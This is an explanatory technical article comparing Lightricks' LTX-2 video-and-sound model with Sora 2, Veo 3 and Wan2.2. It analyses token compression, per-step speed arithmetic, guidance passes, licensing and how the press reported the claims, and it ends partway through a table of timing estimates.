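# LTX-2 compared with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan2.2 on speed, clip length and quality

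## The four models and what Lightricks claimed

LTX-2 is an AI model from Lightricks that generates short videos with sound from text or a still image. Lightricks is an Israeli company, founded in 2013 and known for the selfie-editing app Facetune. It opened LTX-2 to customers in October 2025, and in January 2026 it also published the weights, the learned numbers people need to run the model on their own computers. In the technical report *LTX-2*, published the same month, HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) compared the model with three better-known rivals: Alibaba's Wan2.2, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. They reported that LTX-2 was 18 times faster than Wan2.2, that it made longer clips than Veo 3 or Sora 2, and that viewers liked its clips about as much as those of Veo 3 and Sora 2.

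How LTX-2 compares with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan2.2 on speed, clip length and quality depends on the version, the settings and the date. The settings are hard to understand without some idea of how these models work.

### How a video diffusion model works

LTX-2, Wan2.2 and Veo 3 are all diffusion models, as was the first Sora. A diffusion model generates a video by starting from random noise and removing it in a series of steps, guided by the prompt. To train one, engineers add noise to real clips and adjust a neural network until it can predict what to remove.

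Generating video pixel by pixel would be far too slow, since a 121-frame clip at 720p, about five seconds long, contains about 111 million pixels. The main network instead works on a compressed form of the video called the latent. A separate network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), converts frames into the latent and back again. The latent consists of tokens, each representing a small block of pixels over a few frames. The main network is a transformer, the same broad design as a language model, and it compares every token with every other one. Doubling the length of a clip doubles the tokens and roughly quadruples the comparisons, so a model that represents the same clip with fewer tokens starts with a large speed advantage.

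In each denoising step of LTX-2 or Wan2.2, the network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and rate at which the noisy latent should change to become a clean one. The simplest procedure, Euler's method, moves the latent a short distance that way and then runs the network again:

new latent = old latent + step size × predicted velocity

Left to itself, a network of this kind follows the prompt rather loosely. Guidance corrects this by running the network with and without a condition, such as the prompt, and exaggerating the difference. LTX-2 has two conditions to exaggerate, because its picture and its sound also steer each other. HaCohen and colleagues write the guided prediction as

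M̂ = M(x, t, m) + sₜ [M(x, t, m) − M(x, ∅, m)] + sₘ [M(x, t, m) − M(x, t, ∅)]

Here x is the latent of the picture or the sound, t is the text, m is the information from the other medium, and ∅ marks an omitted condition. The weights sₜ and sₘ set the strength of each correction. For their results the team used sₜ = 3 for video and 7 for sound, with sₘ = 3 for both, and they observed that a higher sₘ improved the timing between picture and sound. The formula contains three different runs of the network, so a fully guided step takes about three passes. With both weights at zero, only one pass remains. Practitioners call this setting CFG=1 (CFG stands for classifier-free guidance) because a weight of one means no correction in the more common version of the formula.

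After the last step, the VAE decodes the latent into frames. For sound, LTX-2 uses a decoder to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and another network to turn the spectrogram into a stereo waveform. For 1080p video, the published procedure adds steps before decoding. It makes a base version at about half a megapixel per frame, enlarges its latent, cuts the enlarged latent into overlapping tiles, refines each tile with the same network, and blends the tiles.

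Distillation also saves time. The developer trains a second version of the model to reach a similar result in far fewer steps, usually without guidance. Lightricks' *LTX-2 Model Card* lists 8 steps at CFG=1 for the distilled version. Hugging Face's *LTX-2* documentation gives a default of 30 steps for the full model, which matches the setting for the later LTX-2.5. With all three passes at each step, the full model runs the network 90 times, compared with 8 for the distilled version. A speed figure for "LTX-2" can therefore differ by a factor of ten depending on which version someone ran.

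### The four models

Many earlier systems made a silent video and then added sound to fit, or started from the sound and fitted a video to it. HaCohen and colleagues argue that neither order can work well because picture and sound each depend on the other. Lips have to follow the speech, for example, and an echo has to suit the room. LTX-2 therefore denoises picture and sound at the same time, in two parallel streams. The video stream has 14 billion parameters and the audio stream has 5 billion, because sound needs much less capacity. One audio token covers about a twenty-fifth of a second, so a 20-second soundtrack takes only around 500 tokens.

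Both streams pass through the same sequence of blocks. Within a block, each stream attends to its own tokens, then to the prompt, then to the other stream, and finally processes each token separately. Video tokens carry a position in height, width and time, while audio tokens carry only a position in time. Attention between the streams uses only the time position, so the sound of a glass breaking is matched to the moment it lands, regardless of where it lands in the frame. Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google, processes the prompt and is not included in the usual parameter count for LTX-2. The team acknowledges that in scenes with several speakers, the model sometimes gives a line to the wrong character.

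The LTX-2 technical report gives two different sets of parameter counts. Its abstract and body give 14 billion for the video stream and 5 billion for the audio stream, but its conclusion describes a 13-billion-parameter video model extended with a 3-billion audio stream. The larger pair is the one to use, since it adds up to the 19 billion in the names of the files that Lightricks released. The 13 billion may refer to the company's previous video model, LTXV-13B, before the engineers added the links to the audio stream, but that would not explain the 3 billion.

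Alibaba released Wan2.2, which generates video without sound, in July 2025, also with open weights. The family has a 5-billion-parameter model and two larger ones, one for text input and one for image input, whose names end in A14B. HaCohen and colleagues call these larger models "Wan 2.2-14B". According to *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each of them contains two expert networks. The first handles the very noisy early steps and lays out the objects and their positions. When the share of noise has fallen by half, the second takes over and fills in the detail. Only one expert runs at a time, so each step uses 14 billion of the model's 27 billion parameters. Wan2.2-A14B is therefore larger in total than LTX-2, even though the two are labelled "14B" and "19B".

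Veo 3 and Sora 2 are closed models. Their makers keep the weights, and outsiders could only send prompts to a server and get clips back. Both models produce sound with the picture. Google introduced Veo 3 in May 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) followed on 30 September, announcing a model with synchronised dialogue and sound effects, an invitation-only iPhone app for the United States and Canada, and a higher-quality variant, Sora 2 Pro, for subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan. Developers later got access through versions dated October and December 2025, so Sora 2 is another name that covers more than one model.

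### The versions behind the name LTX-2

At least five things go by the name LTX-2. Three of them are hosted versions, which run on the company's servers: Fast, Pro and Ultra. Johnson, in *LTX-2 Video Models Explained*, a post on the company's blog, recommends Fast for drafts and storyboards, Pro for everyday work such as advertisements, and Ultra for polished productions. AI News (2025) gave starting prices of $0.04, $0.07 and $0.12 per second of video. The other two are downloads, the full 19-billion-parameter model and its distilled version. (Lightricks also offers the full model in compressed number formats that need less memory.)

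Lightricks launched the hosted version on 23 October 2025, the date of SiliconANGLE's coverage (2025), with Fast and Pro available and Ultra still to come. The weights arrived later than some customers expected. AI News reported that they were due in November, while Johnson promised them for late November in one paragraph of the launch post, *Introducing LTX-2*, and for January in another. In the current licence, Lightricks dates the release to 5 January 2026.

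Neither of Johnson's posts nor the model card identifies Fast as the distilled model and Pro as the full one, though that is a natural guess. The available evidence suggests only that the hosted and downloadable models belong to the same family. The first licence, Lightricks' *LTX-2 Open Weights License 0.X* (2026), covers every version since 23 October 2025, and so treats the hosted and downloadable models as versions of the same model. Help pages from LTX, the company's video brand, place the Fast and Pro versions of the later LTX-2.3 in the same model family and describe differences in quality, cost and functions.

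The hosted service may also differ from the published procedure. Johnson advertises "native" 4K with no upscaling, while the procedure in the technical report uses upscaling to reach 1080p, which has a quarter as many pixels. Perhaps the service works differently, or perhaps "native" is loose marketing. Either way, a result for LTX-2 Pro is only indirect evidence about the weights that people can download. The same is true of the public rankings from 6 November 2025 that the technical report cites. Nobody outside Lightricks had the weights on that date, so the voters must have been judging a hosted version.

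### Open weights and the licence

Zeev Farbman, who co-founded and runs Lightricks, presented the January release as an argument against closed services. In The Decoder's *Lightricks open-sources AI video model LTX-2, challenges Sora and Veo*, he says that current models give impressive results but not the control professionals need, and that he cannot see closed services providing it. He also has an ethical worry: "What concerns me is that someone else will own my augmentation." He would rather have people run AI on their own hardware and settle the ethical questions with a broad community of creators than leave those questions to a few companies.

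The practical side of this case is fairly strong. GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model* points out that a studio can keep unreleased material in-house. It can also train the model on its own characters or visual style, which Lightricks says often takes less than an hour. Outsiders can time an open model on hardware they choose, which nobody could do with Veo 3 or Sora 2. The ethical side is harder to accept in full. HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that realistic synthetic clips can deceive people and ask users to disclose them, but Lightricks has no way of monitoring how people use the model on their own computers.

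Lightricks called the release open source, but "open weights" is more accurate. GamesBeat reported that the model is free for academic researchers and for companies with less than $10 million in annual recurring revenue, while larger companies need a paid licence. Open-source licences have no such threshold, and neither does the standard Apache 2.0 licence under which Alibaba released Wan2.2. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) had already noted that the licence of the previous model, LTX-Video, was not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. In October, AI News expected the release to include the training datasets, but GamesBeat's list of what came out in January has weights, training code and benchmarks, and no datasets. Farbman's later statement, *LTX and the Democratization of Creative Production*, also uses the term "open-weights"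 models.

The licence terms have also changed. An earlier revision of Lightricks's model card links to the January open-weights licence, and a later one to a "community" licence. For the newer LTX-2.5, Lightricks counts the revenue of a company and all its affiliates, so a large group cannot qualify through a small subsidiary. Anyone who distributes a customised copy of that model may also need to pay.

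### Newer versions, and the end of Sora 2

Three of the four models now have newer versions, and OpenAI has withdrawn Sora 2. Lightricks' *LTX-2.3* has 22 billion parameters, as does LTX-2.5, which can generate several connected shots in one pass and which LTX presents as the current model. Google released Veo 3.1 about a week before the hosted launch of LTX-2, so the Veo 3 in the technical report was already the older version. Alibaba has followed Wan2.2 with Wan 2.5 and Wan 2.6. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), was using a great deal of computing power at a time of shortage. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the end of the app and website and 24 September as the end of developer access, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists no replacement. Microsoft,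 which sold access separately, had scheduled the model's retirement for 15 September. In October, The Information published *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. 杨 (2026) summarised that report for the Chinese outlet DoNews in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, writing that OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the weights. In November OpenAI's launch page still had a notice that the product was no longer available. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not offer Sora 2, so any comparison with it has to rely on clips, votes and measurements from before the shutdown.

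### The claims, and what the press made of them

HaCohen and colleagues make four claims about how LTX-2 compares with its rivals. The claims do not all concern the same rivals.

| Claim | Compared with | Support in the technical report |
|---|---|---|
| About 18 times faster per denoising step | Wan2.2-14B | 1.22 seconds against 22.30 on an Nvidia H100 chip, for 121 frames at 720p with CFG=1 |
| Up to 20 seconds of continuous video with stereo sound | Veo 3 (12 seconds), Sora 2 (16 seconds) | Limits stated without a reference |
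| Preference scores "comparable" to leading closed models | Veo 3, Sora 2 | An internal study, with no scores or number of participants |
| Similar results at "a fraction" of the computational cost and time | Closed models in general | No figures |

No row shows LTX-2 beating the same rival on speed, length and quality. The speed test includes only Wan2.2, a silent model, and the report gives no timings for Veo 3 or Sora 2, so the claim about computation is the weakest of the four. Google and OpenAI do not disclose how much computation a clip takes, so Lightricks could hardly have measured it. Outsiders can see prices or waiting times, but these also depend on profit margins, queues and the number of chips used.

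The team makes a stronger claim about open models, saying that LTX-2 "significantly outperforms" Ovi, Character.AI's model for video with sound, in viewer preference and runs faster. It gives no numbers for either comparison. For video quality without sound, it cites public rankings from November 2025, where LTX-2 came third for image-to-video and fourth for text-to-video, ahead of Sora 2 Pro and Wan2.2-14B.

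The autumn launch came with different claims, which are easy to confuse with those of January. AI News reported that LTX-2 generated a six-second high-definition clip in five seconds. That is the time for a finished clip on a hosted service that Johnson says spreads the work over several chips, so it cannot be compared with a time per step on an H100. Johnson also promised "up to 50% lower compute cost than competing models", without naming the models. AI News reported this as a price up to 50% lower, and GamesBeat mentioned only lower cost.

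Press coverage in January shortened the claims further. The body of The Decoder's article describes the speed test properly, including the chip, the resolution, the number of frames and the words "per step". Its list of key points, which is probably what most readers took away, omits "per step" and generalizes from one model to a class, stating that LTX-2 is 18 times faster than "comparable systems like Alibaba's Wan2.2-14B". GamesBeat combined the maximum length and the maximum resolution in a single sentence, reporting clips of up to 20 seconds at native 4K and 50 frames per second. HaCohen and colleagues report the 20 seconds but describe no procedure for going beyond 1080p.

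Leaving out "per step" distorts the speed claim the most. The time to generate a clip also depends on the number of steps, the number of passes per step and the decoding time, so the advantage for a whole clip can be much larger or smaller than the 18-fold advantage for one step.

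## What the 18-times figure measures

The 18-fold advantage comes from a single test, which HaCohen and colleagues describe in a few sentences and a table with two rows. They ran Wan2.2-14B and LTX-2 on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, with a clip of 121 frames at 720p. They switched guidance off and used Euler's method, so each denoising step took one pass through the network. Wan2.2 needed 22.30 seconds per step and LTX-2 needed 1.22, a ratio of 18.3. (Their phrase "single-step Euler solver" could mean that they ran only one step, or that the method needs only one pass per step. Either way, the time per step is the same.)

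The team does not state the number format of the weights, the attention software, the exact frame size, or whether each time is an average or a single run. Alibaba documents its own timings more carefully. Wan-AI's *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B*, the download page for the text-to-video model, lists FlashAttention3, a fast attention program, for chips of the H100's generation and says the times are averages of several samples taken after a warm-up.

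Repeating the runs would probably change the figure little, since timing normally varies by far less than a factor of 18. The missing information about attention software matters more, because Wan2.2 does far more attention computation than LTX-2 and a slow implementation would therefore slow it down more. The published dimensions of the two models allow a rough check of the figure and also explain where LTX-2's advantage comes from.

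### Fewer tokens for the same clip

LTX-2 is fast mainly because it represents a clip with about an eighth as many tokens as Wan2.2-A14B. *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's technical report for the previous version, Wan2.1, describes a VAE that shrinks a video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in both height and width. A further layer groups the latent into two-by-two patches, so each token covers 4 frames of 16 × 16 pixels. Alibaba's configuration file *Wan T2V 14B* has the same values, and Wan2.2-A14B keeps them.

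*LTX-Video* (HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues, 2025) describes Lightricks' predecessor to LTX-2. Its VAE shrinks a video by a factor of 8 in time and 32 in height and width. The model doesn't group the VAE's output into patches, so each token covers 8 frames of 32 × 32 pixels. The LTX-2 technical report doesn't restate this ratio for video, but LTX-2's design builds on LTX-Video's latent space, and the released model has the same ratio.

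Both kinds of VAE encode the first frame separately, so it gets its own slice of the latent. The remaining 120 frames make 30 more slices in Wan2.2 and 15 more in LTX-2. For a frame of 1280 × 720 pixels, Wan2.2 therefore has

31 × 45 × 80 = 111,600 tokens

The count for LTX-2 is slightly uncertain, because 720 does not divide by 32. Lightricks' *LTX-2.5* tells users of the newer model to choose a width and height that do, and the same compression implies the same rule for LTX-2. The team presumably ran the test at 704 or 736 lines. At 704, LTX-2 has

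16 × 22 × 40 = 14,080 tokens

Fewer tokens save computation in two ways. Some layers process every token separately, so their work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the work of attention grows with the square. The *Wan* report gives a formula with these two terms, and for a single pass it comes to roughly

computation per step ≈ 2PN + 4LN²d

where P is the number of parameters, N the number of tokens, L the number of layers and d the width of the network, meaning how many numbers it uses internally for each token. The first term counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The second counts the comparisons between tokens and the weighted sums that follow, which take about 2N²d operations each in every layer.

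Wan2.2-A14B has 40 layers of width 5,120, and LTX-2's video stream has 48 of width 4,096. Both use about 14 billion parameters per step, since only one of Wan2.2's experts runs at a time. For the tested clip, the formula gives the following estimate, in trillions of operations:

| | Wan2.2-A14B | LTX-2, video stream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 111,600 | 14,080 | 7.9 |
| Separate processing of tokens (2PN) | 3,125 | 394 | 7.9 |
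| Attention (4LN²d) | 10,203 | 156 | 65 |
| Total computation per step | 13,328 | 550 | 24 |
| Measured time per step | 22.30 s | 1.22 s | 18 |

The formula is crude. For example, it leaves out the prompt and assumes that every parameter is applied to every video token, which slightly overstates the first term for both models. Still, it puts attention at about 97% of the computation for a clip of a million tokens, which is close to the Wan Team's report that attention can take up to 95% of training time at that size.

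An estimate of 24 is close enough to the measured 18 to make the result believable. Little of the advantage comes from the transformer. If LTX-2's video stream had to process Wan2.2's 111,600 tokens, it would need about 97% as much computation as Wan2.2 does, because its extra layers and smaller width nearly cancel out. HaCohen and colleagues present speed as the main advantage of LTX-2's architecture, which is true only if the architecture includes the VAE. In the earlier LTX-Video paper, they more specifically called compression the main enabler of the model's speed.

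Sound adds almost no computation. Five seconds of it takes about 126 audio tokens, and running those through the 5-billion-parameter audio stream adds roughly 1.3 trillion operations, or 0.2% of the step. But those 5 billion parameters account for the whole difference between the labels "19B" and "14B" in the technical report's table. LTX's product page nevertheless counts Wan2.2-14B among the "smaller models" that LTX-2 outperforms.

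### Did Wan2.2 get a fair run?

Dividing the estimated computation by the measured time gives the chip's working rate, roughly 600 trillion operations per second for Wan2.2 and 450 trillion for LTX-2. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 990 trillion for ordinary 16-bit numbers, and real programs fall well short of that.

So Wan2.2 ran at about 60% of the chip's peak, which is good for a workload of this kind. That rate suggests that the attention software was not slow and that the chip did not spend much of each step waiting for weights to arrive from the computer's main memory. Slow attention software would have exaggerated LTX-2's advantage, because attention makes up about 77% of Wan2.2's computation but only 28% of LTX-2's. Running attention at half speed would have lengthened each model's step by about its attention percentage, making a true 13-fold advantage look like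 an 18-fold one.

The comparison would be unfair if the team had used 8-bit numbers for LTX-2 alone, because a chip can work faster in 8-bit numbers than in 16-bit ones. The rates can't rule this out, but 450 trillion operations per second doesn't suggest it, since 16-bit arithmetic can easily reach that rate. LTX-2's lower rate is also why the measured ratio is 18 rather than 24. Shorter sequences and a small audio stream probably keep less of the chip busy, and a step's fixed overheads take up a larger share of the time when the step lasts only a second.

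Anyone with an H100 could settle the matter by repeating the test.

### Longer clips, larger frames and different frame rates

HaCohen and colleagues add that the gap widens at higher resolutions and longer durations. They give no timings for this, but it follows from the formula. In a short, small clip there are few tokens to compare, so the first term dominates and the ratio stays near 8, the ratio of the token counts. In a very long or large one, attention dominates and the ratio climbs towards the square of that, in the mid-60s. The tested clip lies in between. The same formula gives these estimates for other clips:

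| Clip | Tokens, Wan2.2-A14B | Tokens, LTX-2 | Estimated ratio of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 frames at 832 × 480 | 48,360 | 6,240 | 16 |
| 121 frames at 720p (the test) | 111,600 | 14,080 | 24 |
| 241 frames at 720p | 219,600 | 27,280 | 34 |
| 121 frames at 1080p | 252,960 | 32,640 | 34 |
| 481 frames at 720p | 435,600 | 53,680 | 44 |

The claim is therefore right, but it mostly concerns clips that Wan2.2 is not intended to make. Wan-AI describes the 14B as a model for five-second clips at 480p and 720p, so the last three rows are well outside its intended range. The 1080p row is hypothetical for LTX-2 as well, because its published procedure refines 1080p video in tiles.

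The number of frames in the test is a less obvious problem. The test used 121 frames, which make five seconds of video at 24 frames per second. Wan2.2-A14B normally makes five seconds of video from 81 frames at 16 frames per second, and LTX lists it that way too. The test therefore had Wan2.2 generate about 50% more frames than usual.

For five seconds of video at each model's usual frame rate, Wan2.2 generates 81 frames and LTX-2 generates 121. With 81 frames, Wan2.2 has 75,600 tokens and needs about 6,800 trillion operations per step, roughly half as many as in the test. At the rate it reached in the test, each step would take about 11.4 seconds. LTX-2 would still take 1.22 seconds per step, so its speed advantage per step is probably closer to 9 times than 18 times.

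Which figure is fairer depends on what someone wants. Using the same number of frames is reasonable for comparing two networks, and 24 frames per second looks smoother than 16. Someone who needs 24 would have to generate more frames with Wan2.2 or fill in the missing ones with another program. But someone who wants a five-second clip and is happy with Wan2.2's normal 16 frames per second would see about half the advertised advantage at each step.

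### Compression and fine detail

Heavy compression loses detail. Each LTX-2 token uses 128 numbers to represent 8,192 pixels across 8 frames, while each Wan2.2-A14B token uses 64 numbers to represent 1,024 pixels. LTX-2 therefore represents a whole clip with about a quarter as many numbers. Counting three colour values per pixel, its compression ratio is 1:192, compared with 1:48 for Wan2.2.

HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge in the LTX-Video paper that compression at this level limits fine detail. They attribute part of the problem to the small amount of noise that remains in the latent after a limited number of diffusion steps. An ordinary decoder, trained only on clean latents, turns this noise into visible flaws. They found these flaws worse at high compression, particularly in finely textured areas that the latent represents poorly.

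Their main remedy was to have the decoder do the last denoising step. They trained it on latents with varying amounts of noise, up to a fifth of the full range, and had it produce clean pixels directly. Because the decoder works in pixels, it can generate texture that the latent had no room for. In an internal user study, the team compared videos in which the decoder removed a small amount of remaining noise with videos in which it did no denoising. Viewers strongly preferred the videos with decoder denoising, and the difference was clearest in videos with a lot of motion. The paper doesn't give the number of viewers or the share of votes, so the size of the preference is unknown.

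The LTX-Video team also changed how it trained the VAE. In adversarial training, a second network learns to distinguish reconstructed video from real video, and its output helps improve the decoder. That network normally sees one sample at a time, so it can't compare a blurry patch with the original to determine whether it is a flaw or an out-of-focus background. The team gave it the original and the reconstruction together and trained it to identify which was which. This makes the task easier and the feedback more useful, because a patch that is blurry in both versions can be recognised as part of the original. The paper illustrates the gain with one frame of fast, intricate motion, in which the reconstruction has fewer visible flaws.

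A reasonable argument for accepting the loss is that video contains a lot of repetition, which a transformer wastes effort processing. HaCohen and colleagues analysed the latents of 128 video samples and found that, as training went on, the VAE spread information more evenly over its 128 channels, with less overlap between them. Grouping a weakly compressed latent into larger patches would also reduce the number of tokens, but it would leave the repetition in place. This supports doing the compression in the VAE, but does not show that a factor of 192 is harmless. The Wan Team tested how faithfully its own VAE and several others reconstruct 200 short videos, but it does not list LTX-Video's among them, so the two papers do not directly compare how much detail each VAE preserves.

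How much the loss matters also depends on the task. A video made from a text prompt has no original to match, so details such as hair only need to look plausible. When someone animates a photograph, the face or the lettering on a product has to stay the same, and invented detail may be wrong.

LTX-2 appears to have dropped the denoising decoder, since its technical report describes only ordinary decoding and the released decoder has that setting switched off. The clearest evidence that detail suffered comes from the company's chief executive, Farbman, who wrote in *LTX-2.3 and LTX Desktop* that earlier versions handled motion and structure well but that hair and edges were softer than the company would have liked, especially at lower resolutions. He was addressing users who had been sharpening or upscaling their clips to compensate. His admission deserves some weight because he had little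 reason to exaggerate the faults of a product people were still using. Compression may not have been the only cause, because for LTX-2.3 the company rebuilt the VAE and also improved its training data and methods.

With LTX-2.5, Lightricks has returned to something like the original idea. The new decoder is a diffusion model, which LTX credits with better faces, lettering and fine texture. According to ComfyUI, which makes a popular program for building video workflows, the model first generates motion and composition in a latent compressed eightfold in time, and a set of more detailed keyframes, with more keyframes for complicated scenes. A separate stage then renders the final pixels from both. So Lightricks still uses heavy compression to plan the scene, then adds detail with extra computation.

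Lightricks' *LTX-2.5-Diffusers* offers two decoders for the same latents, and the company describes the diffusion decoder as better but heavier than the conventional one. Repeating the H100 test on LTX-2.5 would give the same time per step with either decoder, because that measurement doesn't include decoding.

Upscaling also offsets some of the time saved. For LTX-2.5, Lightricks recommends generating at half the final width and height, enlarging the latent, and making a short second pass at full size, which it says looks better than generating in one stage. In a model with LTX-2's dimensions, one step on a whole 1920 × 1088 frame takes about six times as much computation as one at 960 × 544. The figure of 1.22 seconds per step is accurate for a 720p latent, but sharp 1080p video takes more computation than that figure covers.

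### Wan2.2's smaller model

Like Lightricks, Alibaba tried heavy compression. Its Wan2.2 release included a 5-billion-parameter model with a new VAE. Wan-AI's *Wan2.2-TI2V-5B* (2025) presents this model as the efficient option for high-definition video. The VAE shrinks a video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in height and width, and grouping the result into patches doubles the height and width factors to 32. Each token therefore covers 4 frames of 32 × 32 pixels, which is half as much as in LTX-2 but four times as much as in Wan2.2's 14B model.

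The model makes "720p" video at 1280 × 704, so a 121-frame clip has 31 × 22 × 40 = 27,280 tokens. That is nearly twice as many as in LTX-2, but the network that processes them is much smaller. It has 30 layers and a width of 3,072, according to Stanford's *mstar.model.wan22.config*, documentation for a software package that runs the model. The formula gives about 273 trillion operations for processing each token separately and 274 trillion for attention, a total of 547 trillion, compared with 550 trillion for LTX-2.

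By this estimate, LTX-2's 18-fold speed advantage disappears against the other Wan2.2 model. Actual times could differ somewhat because the H100 may run one network more efficiently than the other, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect a large gap in either direction.

HaCohen and colleagues report that LTX-2 is faster than Ovi, which combines two 5-billion-parameter streams adapted from Wan2.2-5B, one for picture and one for sound, but they don't say how much faster. If Ovi also uses few tokens for sound, it should need only a little more computation per step than LTX-2 at the same settings, so LTX-2's speed advantage may be modest.

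For about the same computation as Wan2.2-5B, LTX-2 applies nearly three times as many parameters to each video token and also generates sound. Larger networks usually produce better video, though LTX-2's extra parameters also have to make up for the detail lost to stronger compression. LTX-2 runs at about the same speed as the 5B and much faster than the 14B, which is similar to it in size.

Lightricks could defend its choice of the 14B by saying that it was the stronger model and the one people were using. The first reason is convincing, because Alibaba promoted the 14B for quality and the 5B for efficiency. The technical report also cites rankings that place LTX-2 above the 14B, and a company that claims to beat a rival on quality should compare speed against the same rival. If Lightricks had used a different model for each comparison, readers could fairly have accused it of picking whichever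 one suited it.

It is harder to tell which model is more popular. Hugging Face has shown 12,737 downloads in a month for the 5B and 9,072 for the 14B text-to-video model. These counts exclude copies that others have repackaged for different software and the separate 14B model for image input, so the 14B may well have had more users overall.

The choice of the 14B is defensible, but the result applies to that model, not to the whole Wan2.2 family. A third row for the 5B would have made this clear, and it would have been easy to add because Alibaba published the weights for both models on the same day.

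## How long a finished video takes

Getting from the time for one step to the time for a finished clip requires several more numbers:

generation time = steps × passes per step × time per pass + text encoding + upscaling + decoding

The H100 test measured only the time per pass, which was 22.30 seconds for Wan2.2-A14B and 1.22 seconds for LTX-2. The user chooses most of the other settings that determine the total time, often by accepting the software's defaults. With ordinary settings, the full version of LTX-2 is an estimated 5 to more than 30 times faster than Wan2.2-A14B for a five-second clip at 720p. This estimate is based on the H100 timings and the computation formula, and it covers only the time spent in the main network.

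### Guidance and the number of steps

Wan2.2 uses ordinary guidance, which takes two passes per step, while LTX-2's formula takes three. Each pass covers both streams, so the separate weights for picture and sound don't add any more. If both models take the same number of steps, the ratio becomes

(2 × 22.30) / (3 × 1.22) ≈ 12

Switching guidance on therefore removes a third of the 18-fold advantage.

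Lightricks' released software can add a fourth pass, which its *LTX-2 ComfyUI Nodes* describes as an extra run of the network with part of its attention disabled. This pass gives a deliberately worse prediction, and the software pushes the result away from it, which helps stop solid objects from breaking up. The sample settings in *LTX-2 Pipelines*, Lightricks' instructions for its code, switch on all four passes, which brings the ratio to about 9.

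Users can also switch some of this off. In *TurboT2VA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-step version of LTX-2 and timed it against the full model at 40 steps. At 512 × 768, the full model took 1.26 seconds per step, and the four-step version, which needs one pass per step, took 0.63. The full model was apparently running two passes per step, the same as Wan2.2. If so, the speed ratio between LTX-2 and Wan2.2 goes back to 18.

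Lightricks also lets users skip steps for picture or sound separately. Its documentation says that skipping every other step for sound alone doubles generation speed, which is hard to believe because sound accounts for only about 0.2% of the computation.

LTX-2 and Wan2.2-A14B usually take a similar number of steps. vLLM's *Wan2.2 T2V A14B Diffusers*, a guide to running the model on a popular open-source server, lists 40 to 50 steps for Wan2.2-A14B. For LTX-2, Lightricks uses 40 in its example and Hugging Face uses 30. Lightricks also offers a method that it says maintains quality with 20 to 30 steps. Another of its methods takes fewer steps but normally runs the network twice in each, so it is safer to count passes through the network than steps.

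### A five-second clip

The ratio of 12 still has Wan2.2 generating 121 frames. With its usual 81, each pass should take about 11.4 seconds. LTX-2 needs its 121 frames, since the published examples run at 24 or 25 frames per second. The ratio falls to

(2 × 11.4) / (3 × 1.22) ≈ 6

At 40 steps, network time comes to about 15 minutes for Wan2.2 and two and a half minutes for LTX-2. With the fourth guidance pass, LTX-2 would take over three minutes, and Wan2.2's time would be a little under five times that.

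The estimate for Wan2.2 looks about right. AC4K, a project that compresses the model to 4-bit numbers, reports about 1,240 seconds for 81 frames at 720p with the default 40 steps. It used an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer graphics card, and describes the speed as comparable with an H100's. The reported time is about a third longer than the estimate, but it covers the whole job.

LTX-2 has no speed advantage over Wan2.2's smaller 5B model at these settings. One pass takes about the same computation in either model, but LTX-2 needs 120 passes (40 steps of three passes each), while vLLM's example for the 5B model uses 100 (50 guided steps of two passes each).

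### Generating small and enlarging

The LTX-2 runs discussed so far, including the H100 test, were at full size from start to finish. Lightricks describes this single-stage procedure as mainly educational and recommends two stages for finished work. Only the first stage, which runs at half the final width and height, uses full guidance.

In the 1080p procedure that HaCohen and colleagues published, the base version sets the composition, the motion and the timing between picture and sound. The later refinement adds fine detail such as skin texture. They split the enlarged latent into tiles mainly to save memory, because a whole 1080p clip may not fit in the chip's memory.

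The two-stage procedure also saves a lot of time, because most of the passes run on a quarter of the tokens. A Hugging Face recipe uses 30 guided steps at the small size and three unguided steps at the large size. *Efficient Audio-Visual Generation via Synchrony-Aware Cross-Modal Sparse Attention* (2026) describes experiments on LTX-2.3 with the same step counts, for ten-second clips at 1280 × 704.

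For a five-second clip of that size, the small version has 3,520 tokens. By the formula, one pass needs about 108 trillion operations, against 550 trillion at full size, and should take about 0.24 seconds on an H100. Thirty steps of three passes take about 22 seconds, and the three full-size steps add less than 4, for a total of about 25 seconds. Running 30 steps in a single stage takes 110. The two-stage method makes LTX-2 about 36 times faster than Wan2.2-A14B at 40 steps, or about 28 times faster if LTX-2's first stage also runs 40 steps.

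The two-stage procedure saves even more time at 1080p. It would take about a minute and a half, ignoring the effect of the tiles, compared with nearly eight minutes for forty guided steps on the whole frame.

These estimates assume that computation time falls with frame size roughly as the formula predicts. Timings from Yang and colleagues support this. Their four-step model took 6.6 times as long at 1024 × 1792 as at 512 × 768, and the formula predicts 7.2 times.

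Wan2.2 can also generate a video at low resolution, which the user could then enlarge with another program. At 832 × 480, each pass should take about 3 seconds instead of 11.4, so 40 guided steps would take about four minutes. LTX-2's two-stage procedure would then be only about 7 times faster, not counting the time the other program takes. The main difference is that Lightricks supplies an upscaler made for LTX-2's own latent.

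### Distilled versions

The distilled version of LTX-2 takes eight steps at low resolution, then three (according to Hugging Face) or four (according to Lightricks) at high resolution, all without guidance. With three, the network runs 11 times, and the first eight runs take less compute. For the five-second clip, the 11 runs take about 6 seconds in total on an H100.

Wan2.2-A14B also has a distilled version called Lightning, which people commonly run with four unguided steps. If they do, the four passes at 81 frames would take about 46 seconds.

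| Five seconds at about 720p | Passes | Estimated network time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-A14B, 40 guided steps | 80 | 910 s |
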